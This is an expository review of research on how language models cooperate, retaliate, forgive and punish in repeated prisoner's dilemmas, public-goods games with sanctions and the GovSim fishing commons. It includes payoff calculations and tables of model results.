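"Unforgiving" describes GPT-4's moves accurately, but it also suggests a doubtful reason for them. If the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the opponent defects in round 1, the other player's best moves in rounds 2 to 10 depend on whether the opponent reacts to them. The table compares the scripted opponent with suspicious tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player that opens with a defection.

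| Play in rounds 2–10 | Points if the opponent always cooperates from round 2 | Points if the opponent plays tit-for-tat from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect every time | 45 | 13 |
| Defect in round 2, then cooperate | 29 | 26 |
| Copy the opponent's last move | 29 | 25 |
| Cooperate every time | 27 | 27 |

Against the scripted opponent, defecting in all nine remaining rounds earns 9 × 5 = 45 points, while cooperating earns 9 × 3 = 27. With the payoffs that GPT-4 actually faced, the totals are 90 and 72. The planted defection in round 1 lowers the player's score by the same amount either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Defecting is therefore the right choice for a player exploiting an opponent that won't punish it, but a player with a grudge over round 1 would make the same moves.

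Against tit-for-tat, the ranking reverses. A player who holds a grudge still earns 5 from its first defection, because the opponent is copying the player's cooperation in round 1, but earns only 1 in each of the remaining eight rounds. The total is 13, compared with 27 for forgiving at once, so a player who wants points should forgive the opponent's first defection. Retaliating once earns just one point less than forgiving at once.

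GPT-4 may have kept defecting after the planted defection because it learned that defecting was safe, rather than because it held a grudge. It never defected against the unconditional cooperator, as a determined exploiter would have, but this also meant that the record of that game never showed what would happen if it did. After the planted defection, GPT-4 retaliated in round 2, and the opponent still cooperated in round 3. Each later round added evidence that defecting was safe. A model that starts out cautious and learns from the record would behave this way, and so would win-stay lose-shift, which repeats any move that has just earned 10 points.

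The two runs with extra information support different explanations. When GPT-4 was told that the opponent would not retaliate, it defected from the first move, which fits exploitation. When it was told about mistakes, it gave up points by returning to cooperation in round 3. If it opened with cooperation as before, it scored 74 points instead of 90. That is hard to reconcile with pure exploitation of a harmless opponent, unless the sentence about mistakes made the opponent seem less harmless.

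Backward induction can't explain GPT-4's moves. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that constant defection is the equilibrium when both players know the number of rounds, but GPT-4 opened with cooperation, and two copies of it cooperated for all ten rounds. In further tests, GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the continuation probability.

### GPT-4 with human partners

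The journal version also had people play against GPT-4. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 participants online, who each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a coordination game. The researchers told them that the opponent could be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. One group played the ordinary model, and the other played a version that had to predict the participant's next move before choosing its own, a method the researchers call social chain-of-thought.

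In the prisoner's dilemma, participants earned about the same with both versions of the model. The Bayes factor for a difference in scores was 0.2, meaning that the data were five times as probable if there was no difference. Mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the version that made predictions (Bayes factor 6.5). These findings are compatible because a participant earns 8 points by cooperating with a cooperating model and 10 by exploiting it.

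The experiment is limited as a test of forgiveness because the participants chose their own moves, so the researchers did not control when a defection happened or whether the person cooperated again afterwards. The researchers used the prediction prompt rather than the sentence about mistakes because prediction had changed GPT-4's behaviour most reliably. They therefore did not test whether GPT-4 would forgive human partners more readily if it were warned that people make mistakes.

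### When defections are accidents

Forgiveness is useful when players make mistakes. Game theorists model mistakes as noise, a small probability that a player who chose to cooperate defects instead, or the reverse. The other player sees only the move and cannot tell whether it was intended.

Noise lowers the payoffs of two tit-for-tat players, because a single slip sets off alternating defections. A second slip is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation, by turning a retaliation into cooperation, or to cause mutual defection, by turning the other player's cooperation into a defection. Over a long game, each of the four possible outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, so the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3, even if slips are very rare.

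A standard description of more lenient players uses two probabilities of cooperating, p after the other player cooperates and q after it defects. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls p reciprocity and q forgiveness. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat keeps p = 1 but sets q above 0, so it randomly forgives some defections.

If two players use the same p and q, their long-run cooperation rate x must reproduce itself from one round to the next:

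x = px + q(1 − x), which gives x = q/(1 − p + q).

With a 1% chance of a slip, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability p = 0.99 after the other player cooperates and q = 0.01 after a defection, so two such players cooperate in x = 0.01/0.02 = 50% of rounds in the long run. If they instead forgive a third of defections, q rises to about 0.34 and x to about 97%. Without slips, the formula gives 0/0 for two tit-for-tat players, because their long-run rate of cooperation depends on their opening moves.

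The generous pair recovers from a slip because the wronged player forgives with probability q, which restores cooperation. If it retaliates instead, the other player faces the same choice. The expected number of retaliations is (1 − q)/q, which is 2 when q is one third and 9 when q is 10%. Affonso included a generous tit-for-tat with 10% forgiveness among the 13 scripted opponents for current models. In ten-round games, such an opponent will usually look like ordinary tit-for-tat, since a run of retaliations would on average take up most of the game.

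If a player forgives every defection, an opponent can defect without being punished. Against a player who forgives with probability q, an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 in one round and 3q on average in the next. In a long game, this beats steady cooperation when (5 + 3q)/2 > 3, that is, when q is above one third. With these payoffs, a player can therefore forgive only about a third of defections without rewarding this strategy over steady cooperation.

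Strategies can also recover cooperation without randomness. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studied noisy games in which players take turns. Its Forgiver strategy defects once after a defection, then tries to re-establish cooperation even if the opponent has defected again, whereas tit-for-tat waits for the opponent to cooperate first. Forgiver may lose points in the short term by making the first move, but it can gain more over the long run. Win-stay lose-shift also recovers without randomness.

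A player using grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. If each of two players defects by mistake 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given round is about 2%, so cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and then ends permanently. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares grim trigger with limited retaliation in games where players can revise their planned actions until a deadline. It concludes that societies whose members cooperate, retaliate and also forgive usually do better. After a defection, grim trigger behaves like always defect. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) proves that, as a result, grim trigger, like always defect, is not guaranteed a large range of starting populations from which it would take over.

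### What a cleaner test needs

For a language model, a good test of forgiveness would combine an opponent who responds, an uncertain end and real noise.

The opponent must respond to the model's moves, or the model gains by exploiting it. Tit-for-tat is the obvious choice, and Affonso used both the ordinary version and the suspicious version, which defects in the first round. But those games had a known last round, so a model that defected near the end could have been reasoning backwards from it.

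When the players don't know which round will be the last, defecting for good can earn much less than forgiving. Suppose the game continues with probability 0.9 after each round and a tit-for-tat opponent has just defected for the first time. Cooperating from now on earns an expected 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Defecting from now on earns 5 points in the next round and 1 in every round after that, for an expected total of 5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14. A model that keeps defecting gives up more than half of the points it could expect, so a higher payoff from exploitation can't explain its choice.

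Noise gives the model a reason to forgive, since the defection may have been an accident. It also produces many defections at different points in the game, so researchers can estimate how often the model retaliates or forgives instead of interpreting its response to a single defection. Later defections are a better test of whether a relationship survives a betrayal, because the players have no relationship yet in round 1.

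If noise flips a language model's cooperation to defection, the next prompt shows that the model defected but not that the move was an accident. A model that acts consistently with its record might then keep defecting. Human experiments mostly avoid this problem because people know when their own move went wrong. For a language model, the record can show both the intended and the actual move, at least for the model's own moves.

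This design can't distinguish a model that forgives out of leniency from one that only maximizes its points, because both will cooperate again with a responsive opponent. Researchers would also need to run the same model against the scripted opponent, which can't retaliate. If the model defects against the scripted opponent but cooperates with the responsive one, it is maximizing its points. If it defects against both, persistent retaliation is the more likely explanation.

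### Does the pattern persist in newer models?

Language models in general are probably not as unforgiving as GPT-4 was in the Akata experiment, although the evidence is thin. A useful test is what a model does after a round in which it defected and its opponent cooperated. Tit-for-tat always cooperates in the next round, while grim trigger never does. GPT-4 never cooperated in this situation.

A model's statements about forgiveness are a poor guide to whether it forgives. In the 2025 tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Gemini once praised tit-for-tat for being nice, retaliatory if exploited and "forgiving" if the opponent returns to cooperation. It wrote this to explain a cooperative move in the condition with a 75% chance of ending after each round, where it almost always defected. It had miscalculated the expected length of the match as 4 rounds instead of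 1.33, and Payne and Alloui-Cros think it would probably have defected without the error.

Tewolde and colleagues measured high defection rates against partners who had just defected, but these rates don't establish whether more recent models forgive. Those partners were strangers who had not yet returned to cooperation, so the rates show caution or retaliation, but not how long either would last. With fixed partners, the same models cooperated in most rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, so there were few defections to forgive.

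An agent forgave a planted defection in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the only 2026 study here that included one. In its game, two agents each choose a number, with payoffs like those of two firms deciding how much to produce. If both choose 5, neither gains by changing alone, but both would earn more at 3.75. In round 6, the experimenters set the opponent's number to 5.625, the most profitable reply to a partner choosing 3.75, and the agent answered with 5. In round 7, they lowered the opponent's number to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75.

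The agent retaliated and then forgave, but under easier conditions than GPT-4 faced. Its opponent went below the cooperative level instead of just returning to it, giving up profit in what the paper describes as an apology. The test was also a single scripted sequence, so it can't show how often agents forgive, or whether they would do so without the concession.

Experiments with people come closer to the design this question needs, because people respond to the model's moves. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 participants played prisoner's dilemmas with an uncertain end against either GPT-5.2 or another person. The study mainly examines how communication before play affects cooperation, so it does not deliberately introduce defections. Its review of earlier work describes GPT-4 as unforgiving after a single defection, but also reports language models that mostly played unconditional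 cooperation or tit-for-tat. A model that plays tit-for-tat forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again, so GPT-4's behaviour was not typical of language models in general.

Longer records of past rounds may make retaliation last, as Liu and colleagues argue. If so, any single figure for a model's forgiveness would depend on how much of the past its prompt contains. Messages could matter too. *From Apology to Action* (2026) fixes the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma round, lets each agent decide whether to apologise, and then tracks whether the apologising agent goes on to cooperate and how its opponent responds. An agent can use an apology to tell its partner that a defection was an accident, which the move alone can't show, but this only helps if agents that apologise cooperate afterwards.

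## Punishment and conditional giving in public-goods and commons games

A player who stops cooperating in a group game hurts every member, including those who did nothing wrong, whereas in a two-player game this hurts only the partner who defected. Experimenters therefore often add sanctions, which let one player pay to take tokens from another. People use sanctions to make free riders contribute, but the language models in these experiments mostly don't. Many prefer to reward other players, and some small models punish the most generous members. Contributions depend largely on the model, although the more capable models also adjust to what others gave.

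### Withholding hits everyone

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee each get 20 tokens per round and the multiplier is 1.6. Each token in the pool then returns 1.6/4 = 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player who contributes c tokens earns

20 − c + 0.4 × (total contributions).

If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If Dee contributes nothing while the others give everything, she earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and they earn 24 each.

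Ann can reply in the next round by contributing nothing as well. The pool then pays 16 tokens to each player, so Ann and Dee earn 36 while Ben and Cal earn 16. Ann's protest lowers Dee's earnings by 8 tokens, but it also lowers Ben's and Cal's by 8 each and raises her own by 12. In the record, it looks the same as free riding. If Ben and Cal also respond by contributing nothing, everyone earns 20.

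Cooperation is still possible in theory, for example if all four players use a group version of grim trigger and stop contributing for ever once anyone free rides. The condition from the prisoner's dilemma then applies with T = 44, R = 32 and P = 20, which gives δ ≥ (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5. But a single slip would end cooperation for the whole group. Cooperating in groups is also harder for models in practice, and they scored low on the public-goods game in CoopEval.

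A milder response is conditional giving, or contributing more when others contributed more. Researchers usually measure it as a slope, the number of extra tokens a player gives for each extra token the others give on average. The slope is 1 for a player who matches the others and 0 for one who gives a fixed amount. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, puts the slope for human conditional givers at 0.5 to 0.7, citing a 2001 experiment by Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr.

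A slope below 1 can make contributions fall over time, even without punishment. If each player gives 60% of what the others gave on average in the last round, contributions that start at 10 tokens fall to 6, then 3.6, then 2.2. People typically start by giving about half of their endowment and give less as the game goes on, but their contributions fall more slowly than in this example.

### Paying to punish

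A sanction is a costly deduction that one player imposes on another in a separate stage after the contributions. At the usual price, one token buys a punishment point that removes three tokens from the target. Sanctions hit only the player at whom they are aimed, and they leave the pool alone. In the example, let Ann, Ben and Cal each assign two points to Dee after she free rides:

| Round | Each contributor earns | Dee earns | Group total |
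|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 20 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Dee contributes 0, no sanction | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Dee contributes 0, six points against her | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Dee would have earned 32 tokens by contributing, so the sanction makes free riding unprofitable. Any total above four points would have been enough, because she gained 12 tokens by free riding. The sanction costs the group 24 tokens in that round. But if Dee contributes in the next round, each of the others earns 32 tokens instead of 24, which more than recovers the two tokens each spent on the sanction.

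But Ben earns those extra 8 tokens whether or not he helps to punish Dee. He would do best if Ann and Cal paid for all of the punishment, so punishing is itself a public good. If the players know which round is the last, nobody gains by punishing in that round, and backward induction predicts no punishment and no contributions in any round.

People punish even when they bear the cost and others get the benefit, which Fehr and Gächter called altruistic punishment in 2002. According to Teo's summary of the human experiments, final-round contributions are about 3 tokens out of 20 without sanctions and about 15 with them. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported in 2008 that some players also punished generous contributors, and that how often they did so varied widely between societies. One explanation of this antisocial punishment is that free riders take revenge for having been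 punished themselves. Where it is common, sanctions stop encouraging people to contribute, because giving more no longer protects them from punishment.

### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in 2006 in which people chose each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Many started in the sanction-free group, but by the end about 93% were in the sanctioning group.

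Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same choice between a sanctioning group and a sanction-free group. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picked a group, decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute, and received an equal share of its group's pool, multiplied by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens on each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient, and each token spent on reward gave the recipient one. Agents in the sanction-free group kept the extra 20 tokens. Each agent therefore earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if no one contributed.

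Each agent saw a record of the last five rounds that included its own choices, payoffs and sanctions, as well as the reasons it had given at the time. Most experiments leave out these reasons. The record also showed the other agents' choices and payoffs, but under labels that the program reshuffled every round, so an agent could react to the group's past behaviour but not to a particular member's. Agents could single out individuals only in the sanctioning stage, which listed that round's contributions.

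Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer in a round.

| Model | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Chose sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
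| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The models fell into four types by how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds. The four ordinary models were increasingly cooperative. OpenAI's o1-mini was increasingly defecting, since it left the sanctioning group and drifted towards giving nothing. The low and medium settings of o3-mini stayed near 10 tokens throughout. The high setting of o3-mini and o1-preview were unstable and swung between cooperation and defection, but each was run only once because of its cost, so "unstable" describes one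 game per model.

Every model rewarded more than it punished, while the people in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens because the punisher pays one and the target loses three. Under the payoff rules above, the average agent earns 40 tokens, plus 0.6 for each token it contributes, minus 4 for each punishment token it assigns. GPT-4o's contributions imply earnings of 48.2 tokens per round, almost exactly what it earned, so it hardly punished. Llama's imply 51.2, but punishment reduced its earnings by more than 4 tokens per round. The high setting of o3-mini should have earned 47.5 but earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

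Higher contributions did not always lead to higher payoffs. GPT-4o mini contributed more than GPT-4o, yet it earned less than o3-mini on its low setting, which gave a third fewer tokens. When a group punishes often, it needs large gains in cooperation to make up for the payoffs lost to punishment, and these groups didn't get them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also varied the game for Llama and o1-mini, with one run per variation. Llama gave 92–94% of its endowment whether punishment was weaker, costlier or unchanged, and whether the multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5. Llama's cooperation therefore looks robust, but this also means that the threat of punishment had little effect on it. o1-mini's contributions fell from 27% to 7% of its endowment when the multiplier was raised to 2.5, although a higher multiplier should make contributing more attractive.

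### Does reasoning make models free ride?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning undermines cooperation. The models' written justifications fit this conclusion. GPT-4o, used as a classifier, found a cooperative argument in about 92% of the contribution decisions of the increasingly cooperative models and in 28% of o1-mini's. One o1-mini agent noted that the others had been giving around 10 tokens and used this record to exploit the group by giving nothing.

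But the reasoning models all came from OpenAI, and most of the ordinary models came from other companies or a different generation, so the two groups differed in more than reasoning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) made a closer comparison by pairing each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same company. Four players played a single round, and the experimenters doubled the pool.

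| Pair (ordinary / reasoning) | Cooperated, ordinary | Cooperated, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without / with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in all four pairs, but Claude still cooperated almost every time with reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without it. Which company made the model mattered as much as whether it reasoned. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models may also be limited to one generation, since the late-2025 models in CoopEval defected in single-round games with or without reasoning.

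The same researchers tested punishment in single scripted situations where spending 6 points removed 30 from a wrongdoer. When one player had taken points from another and the model was a bystander, GPT-4o punished the taker in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. When the model itself had given points to a partner who gave nothing back, GPT-4o punished in only 13 trials and o1 in 4. The second situation is closer to free riding, and GPT-4o's reluctance to punish there fits its near-total lack of punishment in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, punished in every trial of both situations.

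When different models share a group, punishment can cancel out the gains from cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models play a ten-round public-goods game with punishment, with and without one-word messages. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the endowment, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Higher contributions raise the group's total before sanctions, so the loss must have come from punishment. With a multiplier of 4, everyone contributed and payoffs rose slightly, but that version is not a dilemma because, in a group of four, each contributed token returns a full token to the contributor.

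### Small models that punish generous players

Teo, an independent researcher in Singapore, compared models directly with people in a working draft of June 2026. The human data came from 96 people in St. Gallen who played the game without sanctions in a 2008 study by Herrmann and colleagues. The rules were the same as in the example above, with four fixed players, 20 tokens, a return of 0.4 and ten rounds. The models were six sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The prompt listed the agent's own contribution, the others' contributions and the agent's earnings for every earlier round.

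In the version with sanctions, agents could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the other members at the usual price, and the targets did not learn who had punished them. To measure targeting, Teo regressed the punishment agents received on their contributions. A positive slope means that larger contributors received more punishment.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Final contribution, no sanctions | Final contribution, with sanctions | Targeting slope |
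|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Sanctions raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' contributions by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens at all six model sizes. At three sizes, larger contributors clearly attracted more punishment. At two others, the slope of punishment on contribution was close to zero. The largest model punished low contributors, as people mostly do.

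The drop in contributions may be an effect of wording. Teo also tested the same sanction under the labels "deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment", and no label was consistently best or worst. The 7-billion model gave 16.0 tokens in the final round when the sanction was called a fee, slightly more than the 15.6 it gave without sanctions. The 14-billion model's final contribution ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 depending on the label. The differences between labels were larger than the effect of sanctions in the table, so the safest reading is that sanctions did not help, and it is unclear whether they did harm.

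To test for revenge, Teo correlated the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it handed out in the next. The correlation lay between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size, and Teo concludes that the models did not retaliate. Two of the three models that punished generous players already did so in round 1, before anyone had been punished. The third, the 7-billion-parameter model, targeted low contributors in round 1 (a slope of −0.54) but large contributors over the whole game.

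The correlation is weak evidence about revenge, because the agents may not have known that they had been punished. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier rounds or sanctions received. If the agents saw nothing else, they could have inferred a punishment only from their earnings, if at all. People in such experiments are told how much others deducted from them. The missing information could also explain why sanctions didn't raise contributions, since free riders can't respond to penalties they don't know about.

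Teo treats the targeting slope as a secondary result that needs replication, because it changed direction across sizes and moved substantially between wordings. Teo also notes that the models answered in free text and that the program recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not extract a number, so the measured amount of punishment is a lower bound. Teo argues that this has little effect on the slope and the correlation because they are relative measures. But random false zeros would pull both towards zero, so the parsing problem could also hide some retaliation.

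### Sharing a lake

In a commons game, players take from a shared resource instead of contributing to a pool. Taking less plays the role of contributing, since the player gives up some individual gain and everyone benefits.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, the best-known commons game for language models. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone caught, and then discuss it freely. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

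A full lake can lose half its fish each month and recover completely, so the sustainable catch is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 remain and double to 80. Another month at 12 leaves 20 tons, which double to 40, so there are too few fish for a third catch of 60. If each agent takes 20 tons, the lake is empty in the first month.

GovSim's agents follow the "generative agents" design, in which a program stores each agent's experiences as text and feeds some of them into later prompts. The stored text therefore includes conversations and agreements as well as catches. The agents have no formal sanctions, so they can enforce a limit only by talking. About 54% of what they wrote to each other was negotiation, and about 1% was punishing or excusing behaviour.

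Each model played 15 runs. GPT-4o kept the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in 53% of them, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, the 110-billion-parameter Qwen model in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Eight other models never succeeded, and for most of those the resource collapsed in the first month.

Agents choose their first catch before they have talked or have any record of each other, so a collapse in the first month isn't a failure of reciprocity. The weak models mostly failed because their first catch was too large, and a better memory could not have saved them. Piatti and colleagues reached a related conclusion by adding one sentence to the agents' memory, a warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Average survival rose by four months. The sentence also gave the agents the correct limit, which the program had calculated, so it may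 have helped more by sparing them the arithmetic than by making them less selfish.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again lasted 12 months, as did the newer DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models failed within about a month. The study also tested a reversed version in which housemates had to remove rubbish instead of sharing fish. The arithmetic was the same, but nearly all models succeeded, including GPT-4o mini. How greedily a model plays at the start therefore depends on the story as well as the payoffs.

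Two papers from September 2026 change GovSim further. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-governance during a collapse of the commons. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussion and the sentence about what happens if everyone overfishes. Its agents see only the current stock and every agent's earlier catches, so any response to others must be based on those catches.

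### Matching others or keeping to a level

The capable models do adjust to what others give, but many differences between models come from the level at which they open.

Teo, by contrast, proposes that a language model takes its level of reasoning from the type of game and keeps it for the whole game. The levels come from level-k theory, in which a level-0 player does not think about the others, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Over ten rounds, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens on average. The 32-billion-parameter model also kept giving its usual amount when the prompt announced the final round, except at one temperature setting.

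But the same models gave more when Teo told them directly that the other three players would give more. The slope was 0.12–0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.25–0.34 for the 7-billion model and 0.47–0.70 for the 32-billion model, roughly the human range. Teo interprets these results together as showing that the models have a best-reply rule but don't update it during play.

Level contributions over ten rounds don't show that the agents ignored past rounds, because each group consisted of copies of one model. Suppose each agent gives 5 tokens plus half of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If all four open at 10, each then gives 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and contributions never change even though every agent responds to the others in every round. If they open at 14, they give 12, then 11, and move toward 10. Human contributions can fall because groups mix different people,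 and conditional givers give less when free riders do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* also used groups of copies, seven in each, so its "no change" type could be a fixed rule or agents matching each other at 10 tokens.

Mixed groups can show whether models adjust to others or keep to a fixed level of cooperation. Li and Shirado combined GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds and ran each combination 100 times. Each prompt reported the previous round's choices and earnings. GPT-4o cooperated about 95% of the time at the start and o1 about 20%, so a group with two of each started at 57.5%. Both models then adjusted to the others, with GPT-4o cooperating less and o1 cooperating more. GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more than o1's rose, so the group ended below 50%. The fall was larger in groups with more o1 agents. In groups of four o1 agents, cooperation stayed near 20%, since they had no partners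 with a higher level to match.

Curvo and colleagues found a similar adjustment in the lake. A single GPT-4o mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut its catch to a sustainable level after four DeepSeek-V3 agents objected, and the group lasted all 12 months. With two GPT-4o mini agents, the group survived in only one run in three, and with three it never survived. Because the agents talked to each other, it is unclear whether the GPT-4o mini agent was responding to the others' catches or to their request. In the paper's printed example, it offered to take less if everyone else did the same.

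Text about other games can also change how much agents contribute. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents first play short dilemmas in which defecting is the rational choice, and had Claude Opus 4.1 write strategic lessons from them for the next prompt. These agents then earned an average of 154 tokens in a ten-round game with punishment, compared with 212 for agents that had played no earlier games. When the researchers replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully, agents that had played the same earlier games earned 251. One agent given the strategic lessons cited them as its reason to defect in round 1, before anyone had acted in the new game.

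## How many past rounds the prompt contains

A longer record of past rounds can raise cooperation, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the agent uses the extra rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game in one large test, copies of the same model cooperated less when the prompt contained 80 past rounds than when it contained two. Five of the other 10 combinations involved the prisoner's dilemma, the game that most other studies use.

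### One slip under two rules

Suppose Ann and Ben have cooperated for a long time, and Ann then defects once by accident. Each player looks at the other's moves in the last k rounds. Under a strict rule, a player defects if any of those moves was a defection, and under a majority rule, only if more than half were.

With k = 1, both rules amount to tit-for-tat, so Ann and Ben take turns defecting for ever.

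With k = 2, the strict rule ends cooperation permanently. In round 2, Ben defects in response to Ann's slip, while Ann cooperates because she has seen only cooperation. In round 3, Ann sees Ben's defection from round 2 and Ben still sees Ann's slip from round 1, so both defect. From then on, each player's window always contains a defection by the other, so both keep defecting. The same happens with any larger k.

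The majority rule with k = 2 has the opposite effect. In round 2, Ben sees one defection in two moves, which isn't more than half, so he cooperates and the slip doesn't lead to another defection. With a larger k, a single defection is an even smaller share of the window.

| Round | Either rule, k = 1 (Ann, Ben) | Strict rule, k ≥ 2 (Ann, Ben) | Majority rule, k ≥ 2 (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ann's slip) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
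| 2 | C, D | C, D | C, C |
| 3 | D, C | D, D | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | D, D | C, C |
| 5 | D, C | D, D | C, C |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 2.5 points per round in the long run in the first case, 1 in the second and 3 in the third.

Even under the majority rule, a longer window doesn't always make agents more forgiving. Suppose Ann slips in rounds 1 and 2. With k = 2, Ben defects once, in round 3, and both cooperate from round 4. With k = 4, Ben doesn't react, because two defections in four moves are only half. With k = 3, Ben sees two defections in three moves and defects in rounds 3 and 4. Ann then does the same in rounds 5 and 6, and they continue taking turns defecting indefinitely.

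The window also sets the price of making up. If Ben follows the strict rule, Ann's slip stays in his window for k rounds, and he defects throughout. Ann can win him back by cooperating in all k rounds for 0 points each, after which both earn 3 per round. If she defects instead, she earns 1 per round for ever. Making up pays when

3δᵏ > 1.

This holds only up to k = 4 at δ = 0.8, but up to k = 109 at δ = 0.99. At the higher δ, Ann should therefore accept 80 rounds of punishment if necessary, though few players would.

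*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out that the number of past decisions a player remembers limits the strategies it can use. Adding past rounds to the prompt never removes a strategy, since an agent that sees 80 rounds can still play tit-for-tat by using only the most recent one. If its cooperation rate changes with the number of rounds shown, the extra rounds must be affecting its choices.

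### Seven models and windows of up to 80 rounds

Liu and colleagues tested windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. The seven models were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, Google's Gemma 3, Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. In each run, two or three copies of the same model played one of the four CoopEval games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, the traveler's dilemma or the trust game. Each combination of model, game and window had three runs.

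Each prompt contained the round number, the rules and, for each visible round, every player's move and the agent's own payoff. It also told the agent that the other player would see its move later, that another round would follow with 99% probability, and that its goal was its long-run total payoff. The actions had neutral labels such as A0 and A1. The agent had to reason in up to 500 words before choosing. In the main runs, which the tables below report, all players in a game had the same window.

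The table gives cooperation rates in percent with a window of two rounds and, after the arrow, with a window of 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 99.8 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 50.8 → 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88.9 → 8.0 | 98.0 → 98.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 100 → 100 | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100 | 45.0 → 2.2 |
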